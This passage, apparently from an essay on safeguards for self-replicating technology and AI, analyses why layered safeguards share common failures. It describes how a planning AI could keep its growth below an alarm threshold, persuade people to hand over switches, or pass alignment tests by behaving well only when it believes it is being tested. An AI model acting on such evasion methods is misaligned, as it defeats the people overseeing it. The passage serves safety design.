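A planner can look for a single method that defeats all the safeguards together, such as stealing an administrator's password. If such a method succeeds with probability q, the total risk is

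q + (1 − q) × p^k

If there is a 1 percent chance that a single failure disables every safeguard, the risk stays at about 1 percent whether there are five safeguards or fifty. The designer would do better to make sure that no one password or person can switch them all off than to add more of the same kind.

Safeguards built into the replicator, such as termination dates, generation counters and encrypted blueprints, depend most on the replicator not planning. Alarms have a similar weakness. Freitas's infrared satellites would catch fast-growing goo, but an AI that knew the alarm's threshold could keep its growth below it. Missing parts, scarce hardware and switches controlled by other people are harder to get around because the AI has to obtain something it does not have, though it might still buy the parts or persuade someone to hand over the switch.

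Another possible safeguard for AI is to build a system that does not want to escape its limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes (isolated computer environments) for models in research, close monitoring of models used inside the company, and tests of alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Sandboxes and monitoring resemble the sealed laboratories and audit trails in the Foresight guidelines, but alignment tests were unnecessary for the machines those guidelines covered, which had no goals. Such tests are hard to rely on when a model can plan. Anthropic warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", so a model could pass by behaving well only while it believed it was being tested.
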